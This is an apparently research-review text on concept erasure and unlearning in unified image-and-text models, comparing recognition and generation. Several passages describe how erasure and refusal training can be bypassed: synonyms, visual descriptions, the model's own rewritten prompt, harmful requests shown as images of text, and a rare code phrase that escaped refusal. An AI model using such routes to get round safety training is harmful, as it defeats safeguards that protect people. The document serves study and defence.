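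BAGEL answered 88.17 per cent of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text but only 58.50 per cent in images, and 52.24 per cent in both. If the text and image results were unrelated, it would be expected to get 51.6 per cent right in both (0.8817 × 0.5850), so knowing the answer in text made a correct image hardly more likely. The comparison is rough because BAGEL got few of these questions wrong in text.

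A gap like this doesn't prove that the model stores its knowledge in two places, since a model can store the answer and still draw it badly. FLUX.1-dev, which only generates images, scored 57.14 per cent on the same image prompts, almost the same as BAGEL. Another unified model, UniWorld-V1, scored 93.28 per cent in text and 92.74 in images, so a large gap is not inevitable. On questions about the result of changing a picture, BAGEL scored higher in images than in text, with 75.74 per cent against 59.15.

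GapEval also gives each model a combined gap score from 0 to 100, but the separate percentages are more informative because the combined score includes a penalty for failing both versions of a question. Emu3.5 answered 3 per cent of the counting questions correctly in text and none in images, yet its gap score was 93.24. Without the penalty, the published formula would give about 66.

### Training one side at a time

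Wang and colleagues then changed facts in Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL. To add knowledge, they collected about 2,000 obscure landmarks, celebrities and living things, and kept about 100 that the models could not recognise or draw. To alter knowledge, they swapped the names of about 50 pairs of common objects, such as a microwave oven and a rice cooker.

The researchers trained the model on one version of a swap, recognition or generation, and tested it on both. In the recognition version, the model sees a photograph of a microwave oven and learns to answer "rice cooker". In the generation version, it receives the prompt "microwave oven" and learns to draw a rice cooker.

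Training the models on recognition sharply raised their recognition scores (0.62 for BAGEL and 0.56 for OmniGen2) but left generation nearly unchanged. Training on generation improved generation (0.89 for Show-o) with little effect on recognition. Adding new objects produced a similar pattern, although slightly more knowledge transferred between the two abilities.

When Wang and colleagues swapped names in Show-o, generation also improved more slowly than recognition. Recognition accuracy levelled off at around 0.8 after a few thousand training steps, while generation took much longer to approach that level. An erasure method might therefore need longer training to change what a model draws than to change how it answers, although Obliviate began to work on Liquid quite quickly.

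BAGEL's results come from a different procedure. When the researchers trained it on one task alone, it completely lost the other ability, so they mixed their examples with BAGEL's standard training data. Fine-tuning BAGEL only to stop it drawing a concept could likewise destroy its ability to recognise images.

The lack of transfer could also be due to the reversal curse, in which language models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer when asked about B. The swap experiment trains a model to go from an image to a name, then tests whether it can go from the name to an image. A model could fail this test even if it had a single store of knowledge, because it learned the link in only one direction.

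Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, because they also asked for facts in the same direction as they had taught them. They invented ten characters and trained models on 40 text questions about each. They counted training as successful only if the model then answered every question about the character correctly. One character, Kaelorix, likes strawberries, so a prompt for "Kaelorix's favorite fruit" should produce a picture of strawberries.

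The models rarely succeeded on such prompts, with success rates of 20 per cent for BLIP3-o, 10 per cent for BAGEL and 3 per cent for Janus-Pro. When prompts ran in the reverse direction, describing a character's attributes and asking for a portrait, the rate fell to 10 per cent for BLIP3-o and zero for BAGEL. The reversal curse may therefore add to the gap, but it cannot explain all of it.

Janus-Pro's result is the most surprising because Janus-Pro uses the same language model to answer questions and to choose image tokens. Sharing weights evidently does not guarantee that both tasks can use a new fact. However, the published percentages are consistent with only about 30 test images per model in this direction, so Janus-Pro's 3 per cent would be a single image.

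### Following one edit from the weights to the picture

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a more targeted way than ordinary training does. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build UniKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits made through text. Of these, 964 change an object's colour, material, shape, size or pattern. The other 2,007 change relations, such as a person's occupation or the location of a place.

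One of their examples changes the colour of apples from red to blue. The editing methods alter weights in the middle layers of the language model, where earlier research found that such models mainly store facts. Let $k$ be the vector that one layer receives when the model processes "apple" in the sentence "The color of the apple is". Let $r$ be the change in the layer's output that would make "blue" the most likely next word. In simplified form, the editor adds to the layer's weights $W$ the matrix

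$$\Delta W = \frac{r k^{\top}}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

The layer's output is then $(W+\Delta W)k = Wk + r$, as intended. For another input of the same length, the output changes by $r\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between that input and $k$. An input at right angles to $k$ is unaffected, which protects unrelated facts. But a new sentence about apples might produce an input whose cosine with $k$ is only 0.3, so it would receive only 30 per cent of the change. The three methods in the study are more elaborate because they handle many facts at once and spread each change over five layers.

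After the edit, the researchers check whether the model continues the original sentence with "blue". They then ask it for an image of an apple, such as a studio photo, without mentioning a colour. The language model processes the prompt with its edited weights and passes its output to the diffusion head, which draws the picture. The researchers use a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to check whether the apple is blue.

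The table gives the results for PMET, one of the three editing methods. For the last two columns, Gao and colleagues first had the edited model describe the subject in words, then added that description to the image prompt.

| Model | New fact in text | New fact in image | Description includes new fact | New fact in image after description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.18% | 9.71% | 53.57% | 28.32% |
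| BLIP3-o | 76.30% | 18.51% | 53.20% | 19.29% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.20% | 11.43% | 51.96% | 16.01% |

Without a description, the best image result for any model and method came from BLIP3-o, which showed the new fact in 18.51 per cent of images.

The text score is lenient, however, because it tests only the first token of the answer, after the exact sentence used for the edit. When Gao and colleagues changed the sentence to place the object in a realistic scene, text success fell by roughly 70 per cent on average. Image prompts also use new wording, so part of the gap between text and images may come from edits tied too closely to one sentence.

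The image scores are also hard to interpret because the main results do not include scores for the unedited models. A model prompted for a photo of somebody at work might show the target occupation by chance. The researchers also applied their edits one after another to the same copy of each model, so side effects could build up in a way they would not if only one fact were changed.

### What happens when the model first states the fact

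When the edited Ovis-U1 described the subject before generating an image, the share of its images that showed the new fact nearly tripled, from 9.71 to 28.32 per cent. The edit had therefore changed knowledge that the model could use to generate images once it had put that knowledge into words. OmniGen2 gained less, and BLIP3-o gained less than one percentage point.

Niu and colleagues saw a larger effect with their fictional characters. When BAGEL reasoned in text before drawing, its success rate rose from 10 to 63 per cent on prompts such as Kaelorix's favourite fruit, but only from zero to 15 per cent on prompts in the reverse direction.

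Stating the fact first makes the task much easier because the prompt then includes the word "blue", so the diffusion head no longer has to respond to a subtle change in how the language model processes "apple". The images still lagged well behind the descriptions, perhaps because some of the edited facts, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, are difficult to draw. Asking the unedited model to draw the same unusual objects from a description would show how much of the remaining gap comes from poor drawing.

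Gao and colleagues looked for where the edit loses its effect by comparing the models' internal signals before and after PMET edits in 100 cases. They measured the change as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two signals, so zero means the signal's direction did not change.

| Model | Change at the language model's output | Change at the diffusion head's input | Change at the diffusion head's input after a description |
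|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

The first column is not directly comparable with the other two because it averages the change over individual tokens, while they average the tokens before comparing them. The last two columns show that a description made the signal to the diffusion head change about 8.6 times as much for Ovis-U1 and 2.1 times as much for BLIP3-o. The gains in the images follow the same order.

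In Ovis-U1, the researchers also followed the change through the diffusion transformer and found that its size stayed within about 2 per cent from block to block. They therefore place the loss earlier, in the path from the language model. A fixed connecting layer in that path compresses 4,096 numbers into 1,536. It preserved 34.8 per cent of the squared length of the edit's change, close to the 37.5 per cent expected for a change in a random direction.

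The connecting layer can't be the whole explanation, though. In Ovis-U1, the change was already tiny at the language model's output, before it reached that layer. BLIP3-o has no such layer, and its language model's output changed much more, but most of its images still did not show the new fact. A change can be large enough to alter the next word and still point in a direction that has little effect on the image.

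The diffusion head may also contribute in ways these measurements would not detect. It could have learned during training that apples are red, and keep drawing them red unless the signal clearly specifies another colour. Measuring the signal's size does not show whether older associations in the head's own weights outweigh it. If they do, editing the backbone's knowledge of the Coca-Cola logo could leave the logo's appearance intact in the diffusion head.

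### Facts that a model learns only by drawing

Generation-only erasure changes what a model draws, so experiments that teach facts through drawing are closer to it than text edits are. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught three models 350 invented facts this way. For one fact, they paired a prompt for an image of Arvenbrock's jersey with a training image that showed the number 10, which the prompt didn't mention. After training, they asked in text what number was on the jersey, without showing a picture.

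| Model | Correct in images | Correct in text |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.43% | 8.86% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.00% | 14.57% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.14% | 20.00% |

Random guessing would score about 16 per cent in text, so only SenseNova-U1 did better than chance. The separation was clearest for jersey numbers, where the model drew the right number for 88 per cent of the 50 players but gave it in text for none of them. BAGEL's results are weaker evidence because it had not learned to draw most of the facts.

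Some knowledge did transfer from images to text. SenseNova-U1 learned from images which of two fictional countries is larger, then answered 68 per cent of those questions correctly in text, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers roughly balanced the answers, so a preference for one kind of answer could not easily explain this result.

Extra training strengthened the connection. Li and colleagues trained the models on text questions and answers about half of the invented subjects, then tested them on the other half. SenseNova-U1's average rose to 28 per cent, though the researchers had never taught it those answers in text. Plain text examples did not help GLM-Omni, but its average rose from 14.57 to 26.86 per cent after training on examples in which the model draws a picture, reads it and then answers.

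After this training, SenseNova-U1 was right in text about 44 per cent of the time when its image was right, and 8 per cent when its image was wrong. The calculation combines all seven categories of fact, and shapes and sizes were easy for this model in both forms. That would produce such a gap even if knowing a particular fact in one form did not help with the other.

Even after the extra training, none of the three models gave any jersey numbers correctly in text. When Li and colleagues let the models draw the jersey before answering, SenseNova-U1 got 20 per cent right and GLM-Omni 36 per cent. The models already contained the information but could answer only after drawing the jersey. This is close to what the next section calls modal aphasia, a model's failure to describe in words what it can draw.

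These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to remove a model's ability to draw a concept, because what the models learned to draw had little effect on their text answers. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise the jerseys in photographs.

### Learning one task and forgetting the other

Changing how a model draws can also damage its recognition in general, whether or not the two abilities share particular facts. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from GapEval's, measured this in four models: BAGEL, Janus-Pro, a version of Chameleon that can draw, and OmniDiffusion, which uses one shared backbone and generates images by filling in masked image tokens.

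The researchers taught each model to draw 19 new concepts, one after another, from 6 to 10 images each. They then measured how well it still answered questions in fields such as medicine, finance and driving. In a second experiment, they trained the models on seven recognition tasks and measured the effect on drawing. They scored drawing with Q-Align, which uses a language model to rate how well an image matches its text. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

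| Model | Recognition, after learning to draw new concepts | Drawing new concepts, after recognition training | Ordinary drawing, after recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | −3.6 | −16.5 | −5.8 |
| OmniDiffusion | −2.4 | −10.0 | −1.0 |
| Janus-Pro | About 0 | −4.5 | About 0 |
| BAGEL | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Changing one side damaged the other less in models that separate their weights more by task. This agrees with the theoretical argument that gradients interfere in shared weights, but Janus-Pro is a partial exception. Its adapters were in the shared language model, like Chameleon's, and were of similar size, yet its recognition stayed almost the same on average. Obliviate also changed Janus-Pro's language model without much effect on its POPE score, so two independent studies suggest that this model's general recognition survives changes to drawing fairly well.

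Some gains and losses offset each other in the average. Janus-Pro gained 2.0 points on medical questions and lost 2.4 on driving questions. None of the tasks covers the 19 concepts the model had learned to draw, so this study has the same limitation as POPE.

BAGEL's result was zero because the researchers changed only attention weights in its generation expert. This seems to contradict the GapEval team's finding that training BAGEL on one task destroyed its other ability. The results probably differ because the two teams changed different weights, although neither team tested this. Anyone editing BAGEL who wants to keep its recognition ability should therefore specify which weights to change instead of relying on the default training code.

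### What this means for erasure

If the knowledge a model uses to draw a concept is mostly separate from the knowledge it uses to recognise it, erasing the concept from generation alone should be easier. The experiments support this most strongly for models with many generation-only weights, such as BAGEL, and least for Chameleon.

If the knowledge is separate, erasing a concept through text would also be a poor way to stop a model from drawing it. Suppose a developer trains a unified model to answer that it doesn't know what the Coca-Cola logo looks like. The UniKE results suggest that the model could still draw the logo much as before. A trademark owner who tested only the text answers would wrongly conclude that the logo had been erased.

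UniKE does not measure removal directly. Its judge checks whether the apple is blue, so a green apple would count as a failure, even though it would be a success for erasure because the apple is no longer red. Some of the edits that failed in UniKE may have weakened the original fact without installing the new one.

Adding a fact is also easier than removing one. Training has to create only one path to a new fact, such as a link between the name Arvenbrock and the number 10, while removing a familiar logo requires blocking every path that already leads to it. A new fact can stay on one side simply because training was too short to connect it to anything else.

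During pretraining, a unified model may have seen the Coca-Cola logo in a very large number of photographs, captions and pages of text, and learned to recognise and draw it from the same images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* provides evidence that knowledge passes between recognition and generation at this stage. The researchers trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of image data and added up to 200 billion tokens of plain text. More text improved both abilities, even when the model generated images without a prompt. Knowledge that develops this way may be much harder to remove from only one of these abilities.

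New concepts are also more fragile. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, the first of the 19 concepts had lost between 84 and 90 per cent of its Q-Align score by the time the models had learned the rest. In BAGEL the score fell from 0.81 to 0.09, though the images remained fairly good. When the researchers trained Janus-Pro and BAGEL on recognition tasks, ordinary drawing barely changed. If recently added concepts disappear this easily and older abilities do not, the ease of changing an invented character is weak evidence of how hard it is to erase a famous one.

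The small samples limit the conclusions further. GapEval's fine-tuning study used about 100 new objects and 50 swapped pairs, with a fifth of the data held out for testing. If a test covered 20 objects and none of them transferred, the true transfer rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Niu and colleagues used ten characters, and Li and colleagues had 25 subjects per category after setting half aside for extra training. These samples are large enough to show that most new facts do not transfer, but too small to rule out smaller effects that could matter for erasure, such as a model starting to misname one Coca-Cola can in ten.

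UniKE is large enough to avoid this problem, but it edits the text a model produces about a subject and does not test whether the model recognises that subject in a photograph. GapEval's fine-tuning experiment has the smallest samples but is the most relevant, because it is the only one of these studies that trained models to draw particular things and then asked them to name the same things in pictures.

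## How knowledge in language can bring an erased concept back

Suppose an edited model no longer draws the Coca-Cola logo when the prompt contains "Coca-Cola". Its language model still contains a lot of knowledge about the brand, which could bring the logo back in three ways. A user might use another name, such as "Coke". A user might describe the logo's visible parts without naming it. Or the model might describe those parts itself, if it reasons in words or rewrites the prompt before it draws.

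Researchers have tested whether other names for an erased concept bring it back in unified models, though mainly for nudity. The best tests of descriptions used erased text-to-image models. Nobody appears to have tested whether reasoning can bring a concept back in an erased unified model, so the evidence that it can comes from models with nothing erased.

### Another name for the concept

The simplest failure is when a related word still works, as "naked" did in Janus-Pro after Fan and colleagues erased "nudity". Obliviate did much better. Shakibania and colleagues tested it on the two sets of nudity prompts designed to get around safety measures, and found nudity in only 1 to 12 per cent of images. An erasure can therefore extend well beyond the words used in training, though there is no such result for logos.

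When a model has a language-model backbone, an editor has to account for more names for the same concept. Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned its vocabulary from image captions, while the backbone of a unified model usually starts as a language model trained on far more text, including slang, technical terms and other languages. For example, BAGEL accepts prompts in both Chinese and English, whereas Deng and colleagues had to translate their Chinese prompts to test them on a version of Stable Diffusion 3. Someone who erased a concept from BAGEL under its English name would also need to check its Chinese name.

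If an edit trained on one name for a concept spreads to close synonyms, such as from "Coca-Cola" to "Coke", those synonyms may need no extra work. Names are harder to deal with when they still produce a picture of the concept but have little connection to its usual name inside the language model.

### A description of its visible parts

Wei and colleagues found that erased concepts often came back in text-to-image models when a prompt described them without naming them. They suggest that future methods should erase a concept's internal representation instead of particular words. In a unified model, much of that representation is probably in the backbone, so this advice conflicts with the aim of preserving recognition.

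A language model can make better use of a description than a small text encoder. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or a few dozen words, while a language model can process a page of detail and keep track of which colour belongs to which object. The language model also contains facts that help it interpret indirect clues. Niu and colleagues give the example of "A flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day", which a model can draw correctly only if it connects the phrase with carnations.

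When they draw straight from the prompt, unified models are not much better at using such clues than models that only generate images. Deng and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1 on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge about culture, science, time or place. BAGEL scored 0.52 and Janus-Pro 0.35. Of the generation-only models, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.50 and the older SDXL 0.43. Janus-Pro's low score may partly reflect weaker drawing, but a language model in the backbone does not guarantee that its knowledge reaches the picture.

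No published test shows whether a unified model still draws an erased logo when given a list of the logo's visible features. The closest evidence comes from prompts that hint at nudity, but these suggest a scene without describing what should be visible.

The model itself could also write the description, so the user would not need to know what the concept looks like. How well this works depends on whether the model can put its visual knowledge into words.

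### Models that can draw what they cannot describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) found that this ability can be surprisingly poor, and they called the problem modal aphasia. They first tested ChatGPT-5 on nine famous film posters, including those for *The Matrix*, *Inception* and *Back to the Future*. They asked it to draw each poster from memory in one conversation and to describe the same poster in another, and checked that it had not searched the web.

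Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared each drawing and each description with the real poster and wrote a single checklist for both. The list for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* has 17 items, including that Harry should be holding the Sword of Gryffindor and that Dumbledore should not appear. Claude then graded the drawing and the description against the list. The researchers repeated the procedure three times for each poster and corrected the checklists by hand.

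The descriptions failed 45 per cent of the checks on average and the drawings about 6 per cent. ChatGPT-5 drew the Harry Potter poster almost perfectly. But despite an instruction in the prompt not to mention anything that wasn't there, its description put a wand in Harry's hand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of whom are on the original.

The study lists the results of one grading run for every poster. Added together, they show which kinds of mistake ChatGPT-5 made.

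| Kind of mistake | Descriptions | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something on the poster | 19 of 122 checks | 3 of 122 |
| Got a detail wrong | 24 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
| Added something that is not on the poster | 20 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the researchers wrote those 21 checks after seeing what the model had made up. In this run, the descriptions still failed 35 per cent of the other checks, and the drawings failed 5 per cent.

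The test gives little evidence of how common the problem is. Aerni and colleagues chose well-known posters and left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, which could not reproduce the posters. When ChatGPT-5 offered several drawings, they kept the most accurate one. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT-5's design. If ChatGPT-5 passes drawing requests to a separate model, it would be less surprising that its text answers lack details that its drawings contain.

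### The same gap in open models

To avoid that uncertainty, the researchers ran controlled experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. Harmon has 1.5 billion parameters and generates an image by filling in masked parts over several steps. The researchers trained only the language-model backbone and froze everything else, so anything the models learned had to be in weights they also use to answer questions.

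In one experiment, two models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options. After training, both models drew these features accurately when given a name. The researchers then asked them multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as what colour eyes a named person has. The models' accuracy on these questions was about a third of their accuracy in drawing, and barely better than the 20 per cent or so expected from guessing.

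The other experiment used 840 simple images, each with one shape in one corner of a patterned background. Every shape, position, colour and pattern had its own made-up word, and the models trained on 80 per cent of the combinations. They also drew the remaining combinations accurately, so they had learned what each word meant for a picture and not just memorised whole images. They still could not translate the words into English. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97 per cent of its images, but when asked which corner a word referred to, it scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It did a little better on shapes, scoring about 23 per cent against 14 per cent for guessing.

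Janus-Pro's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed after training, so training had not simply damaged the models' ability to answer questions. Harmon was poor at text tasks from the start and sometimes gave incoherent answers. The researchers discarded those answers instead of marking them wrong, which if anything made the text scores look better.

These results also rule out the reversal curse as an explanation, because both the drawing task and the questions start from the name. They rule out separate weights too, because the drawing knowledge was in the shared backbone. Li and colleagues later saw the same mismatch in BAGEL, which drew a fictional character's triangular badge correctly and then gave the wrong shape in text.

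Aerni and colleagues studied how models go from a name to a description. They did not show the models a portrait and ask whose it was, so their study does not establish whether a model recognises what it has learned to draw.

### A refusal that missed a rare name

Aerni and colleagues also studied what modal aphasia could mean for safety. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content and imagined a developer who does not know that the training data contains a rare code phrase for feet.

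The researchers first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when a prompt mentioned "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten results on Google. They then trained it to refuse requests for feet, using 110 requests written in ordinary words or with deliberate misspellings, and 110 harmless prompts that it should accept. This second stage trained only the model's text replies. They repeated the procedure three times.

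| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Feet, in plain words | 89% |
| Feet, under the rare name | 24% |
| Harmless objects | 0% |

The 24 per cent is an average over three models that differed widely. Two never refused the rare name, so the third must have refused it about 70 per cent of the time. A developer who did not know the name could not tell which kind of model they had.

The models could also still draw feet. They produced recognisable feet for both the plain words and the rare name when the researchers skipped the text reply and had them start directly on an image.

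This study trained the model to refuse rather than erasing the concept. Erasure might have removed feet under both names, or it might also have missed the rare name. Replacing the experiment's second stage with Obliviate would be an easy way to test this, since both methods work on Janus-Pro.

The link to modal aphasia is plausible but indirect. Aerni and colleagues assume that the refusal failed to spread because the models knew the phrase only as something to draw, but they did not report asking the models what it meant. They also taught the models the phrase shortly before teaching them to refuse, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often it occurs with names a model picks up naturally.

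### Why modal aphasia both hinders and helps erasure

Like the UniKE results, modal aphasia suggests that a model would still be able to draw a concept after it was removed from the model's text answers. Aerni and colleagues extend the point to training data. A filter that deletes images whose captions mention nudity will miss nude images with innocent captions, and the model can still learn to draw nudity from those.

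The same weakness could protect an erasure, because a model that cannot describe what something looks like has less information for restoring it. The ETH team does not make this argument. If the Harry Potter poster were erased from ChatGPT-5 and the model then tried to redraw it from its own description, the result would show a boy with a wand surrounded by the wrong characters.

How much protection this offers depends on the concept. Aerni and colleagues expect modal aphasia to be strongest for things that people often show but rarely describe in detail, such as album covers, video game characters and sports club badges. A private person's face probably belongs in this group too, because even a good verbal description fits many people. The Coca-Cola logo does not, because its colours and lettering are simple and people have written about them for decades.

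A user can also write a better description than the model can. Modal aphasia is a failure of memory, so it doesn't prevent a model from describing a photograph a user has just uploaded. Generation-only erasure keeps that ability by design.

Future models may have less of the problem. Li and colleagues reduced it in GLM-Omni with training in which drawing practice was essential. When they kept the same examples but did not train the model on their pictures, its average accuracy in text was 13.7 per cent, roughly the same as before training. Letting the fully trained model draw before it answered raised the average from 26.9 to 41.1 per cent. Telling a model to visualise is not enough. When Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to picture each poster before describing it, without letting it draw, the descriptions were still far less accurate than the drawings.

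### Reasoning in words before drawing

Some unified models write text before they draw, which gives their knowledge another way to affect the image. BAGEL can optionally write a short note about what the image should show, then a longer "refined prompt", before it draws. Its generation expert can use both texts as well as the user's request.

Deng and colleagues trained BAGEL to do this with about 500,000 examples of drawing and image editing. For the drawing examples, a language model expanded each short, ambiguous request into guidance and a detailed prompt, and FLUX.1-dev produced the target image. The option helps most when the user leaves something unsaid. It raised BAGEL's WISE score from 0.52 to 0.70, with the largest gain on cultural knowledge, from 0.44 to 0.76.

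A small text encoder cannot do this, because it turns text into vectors and cannot write text. Many text-to-image services add a separate language model to rewrite prompts, so they can have the same problem, but a developer can replace or remove the language model without changing the image model. BAGEL, however, uses the same weights to rewrite prompts and to answer questions about photographs.

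Suppose the Coca-Cola logo has been erased from a model. When a user asks for a can of Coca-Cola, the model could write that the can is red with flowing white script, then generate the image from that description, which the erasure may not have covered. To judge how likely this is, we need to know when knowledge expressed in text affects the images a model generates.

### When reasoning carries knowledge into a picture

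Niu and colleagues built UniSandbox to answer that question. Besides the fictional characters described earlier, it contains two sets of puzzles that a model must solve to draw the correct image. The first set has 300 arithmetic problems, such as a request to draw 3 − 2 erasers. The answers are all below seven so that a model doesn't fail just because it can't draw many objects.

The second set has 600 prompts with arbitrary rules. In one example, the letter A stands for 1, 1 stands for a cat, and the model must generate the animal that A represents. The prompts come in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model must get both right to score. A separate model grades each image by captioning it and then comparing only the caption with the correct answer.

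| Puzzle | BAGEL, drawing directly | BAGEL, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, one step | 7% | 60% |
| Sums, two steps | 6% | 44% |
| Sums, three steps | 4% | 23% |
| Rules, one step | 0% | 75% |
| Rules, two steps | 0% | 57% |
| Rules, three steps | 0% | 46% |

Niu and colleagues tested Janus-Pro and BLIP3-o without reasoning, and they averaged under 2 per cent. BAGEL could evidently work out many of the answers, but its images rarely showed them unless it wrote them down first.

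Putting knowledge into words also helped with UniKE's edited facts and with the fictional characters, though it helped far less with the characters when the prompt gave the attributes and the model had to identify the character from them. Reasoning in words can pass on a fact only if the model can recall it in words, so it cannot pass on a visual detail that the model can draw but not describe, as happens in modal aphasia.

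When a user requests an erased logo by name, the model has to go from the name to the logo's appearance, which is easier than going from the appearance to the name. The harder direction may also be less of an obstacle for a famous brand than for an invented character, because ordinary text mentions a brand's name both before and after its features.

Some of this recall may happen even when the model writes nothing. BLIP3-o collects information for its diffusion head in a series of extra vectors called queries. Niu and colleagues translated these vectors into words for a prompt about Kaelorix's favourite fruit. Words about the character, such as "kid" and "male", were prominent in the middle queries, and words for strawberries appeared towards the end. Niu and colleagues compare this to silent reasoning, but BLIP3-o still failed on most prompts of this kind.

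Training can also teach a model to draw directly what it previously needed written reasoning to draw. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL solve puzzles with reasoning and keep only the images it recognised as matching the request. They then trained it on the requests and images without the reasoning. Drawing directly, it now solved 29 per cent of the one-step sums, up from 7. On the rule puzzles, training from easy to hard raised its scores from zero to 64, 46 and 27 per cent. If reasoning can restore an erased concept, this kind of training might restore it permanently, even for users who switch the reasoning off, but nobody has tested that.

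### Drawing from the rewritten prompt alone

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the other material in a model's context strongly affects the image it generates. The benchmark has 2,000 prompts that imply what the image should show without stating it. One type gives computer code and asks for what the code would display, and another asks for certain letters of a word. The study compared three ways of generating images in eight unified models, using 500 of the prompts for the main results.

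| What BAGEL draws from | All tasks | Tasks that require lettering |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 6.6% | 9% |
| The original prompt, its reasoning and the refined prompt | 17.8% | 11% |
| The refined prompt only | 62.6% | 86% |

All eight models did best with the refined prompt alone, although the weakest reached only 14.4 per cent. BAGEL's reasoning was correct in 93.4 per cent of cases, so most of its failures occurred when it turned that reasoning into an image. When Yang and colleagues repeated the refined prompt eight times, BAGEL's score fell only to 56.6 per cent, so length was not the main cause. They suspect that the earlier text distracts the model, and found that BAGEL gave its rough reasoning more than half as much attention as the refined prompt while generating the image.

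This matters for erasure for two reasons. Logos often consist of lettering, which is where the refined prompt helped most. Also, if the rewriting replaces the brand's name with a description, an image generator given only the refined prompt never receives the word meant to trigger the edit. Including the original prompt keeps the name, which may still trigger it. The same erased weights could therefore perform differently depending on how a product passes text to the image generator.

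Rewriting a request does not have to bring an erased concept back. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, turns many forbidden requests into harmless ones. But preventing the concept's return this way depends on training the reasoning as well as the drawing. *LEMUR* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from models that read images and reason about them but do not draw. Methods that removed a fact from these models' final answers left most of it in the preceding reasoning. A unified model that drew from such reasoning would still have the fact available in words.

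BAGEL would be the obvious model for a direct test. Researchers could erase the Coca-Cola logo from its generation expert and then count how often the logo appears when BAGEL draws from the user's prompt, when it reasons first, and when it receives only its own refined prompt. They would need the same three counts for the original model, because rewriting a prompt can make a logo easier to draw even without erasure.

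## Unlearning experiments on models that read images but do not draw them

A vision-language model takes in images but answers only in text, so it resembles the recognition half of a unified model. Researchers have studied unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a trained model) far more in these models than in unified ones. The usual aim is privacy. If a model has learned where somebody was born, a user can get that fact by typing the person's name or uploading a photograph. Several teams removed knowledge using one of these kinds of query and then tested the model with the other.

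Unlike generation-only erasure, this work usually aims for forgetting that spreads to every route.

### Refusals learned from text or from images

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in three models whose language models come from the same family but receive images differently. LLaVA-1.5 converts image features into tokens with a small two-layer network, InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS reads the image through extra attention layers placed throughout the language model.

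The researchers targeted the models' willingness to answer harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. Training made the harmful answers less likely, taught a fixed refusal, and kept predictions on ordinary questions close to the original model's. They trained one version of each model on 1,500 written requests and another on 1,500 requests paired with images, changing only adapters in the language model.

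After training on text, all three models answered fewer than 5 per cent of 500 harmful requests presented as images. Training on images carried over to text less reliably. The table shows how the image-trained models responded to 72 written questions about the same harmful topics, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Answers without a refusal | Answers a safety classifier judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
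| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between the two columns. The first column includes gibberish, and the classifier missed 74 per cent of the answers that human annotators judged unsafe after unlearning.

To find out which parts of the network mattered, Balaji and colleagues repeated the image training with adapters in different places. Changing the language model affected responses to text-only requests, but changing only the vision encoder or only the connector between the two did not. This is unsurprising, because text-only requests do not use those parts, but it fits the earlier argument for editing generation-only weights.

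Suppressed answers returned without any retraining when the researchers gave the text-trained models harmful requests as pictures of writing in 11 new styles, including role play and other languages. Between 58 and 69 per cent of the answers lacked a refusal, and the classifier labelled 16 to 39 per cent unsafe. The 500 earlier images had also shown written requests, so new styles and wordings were enough to undo much of the apparent transfer. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the training mainly changed when the models refuse and left the harmful knowledge in place.

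They reduced the problem by estimating which blocks of the language model most affect the other kind of input and training only those. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of text answers judged unsafe fell from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent, although the share of answers without a refusal rose slightly. Someone editing a unified model could try the same estimate in reverse, to find blocks that affect drawing but have little effect on recognition.

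### Facts about real people and places

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied facts instead of refusals. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could already recognise by name and by sight. Every question has two versions. For example, one asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows a photograph and asks where the person in it was born. They used one photograph of each subject for unlearning and a different one for testing.

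They compared four unlearning methods. The strongest was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give the original answer a lower probability than an untouched copy does. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B (8 billion parameters) answered correctly after they applied NPO to all its weights.

| Unlearning data | Questions by name | Questions with a photograph |
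|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with photographs | 62.9% | 45.2% |

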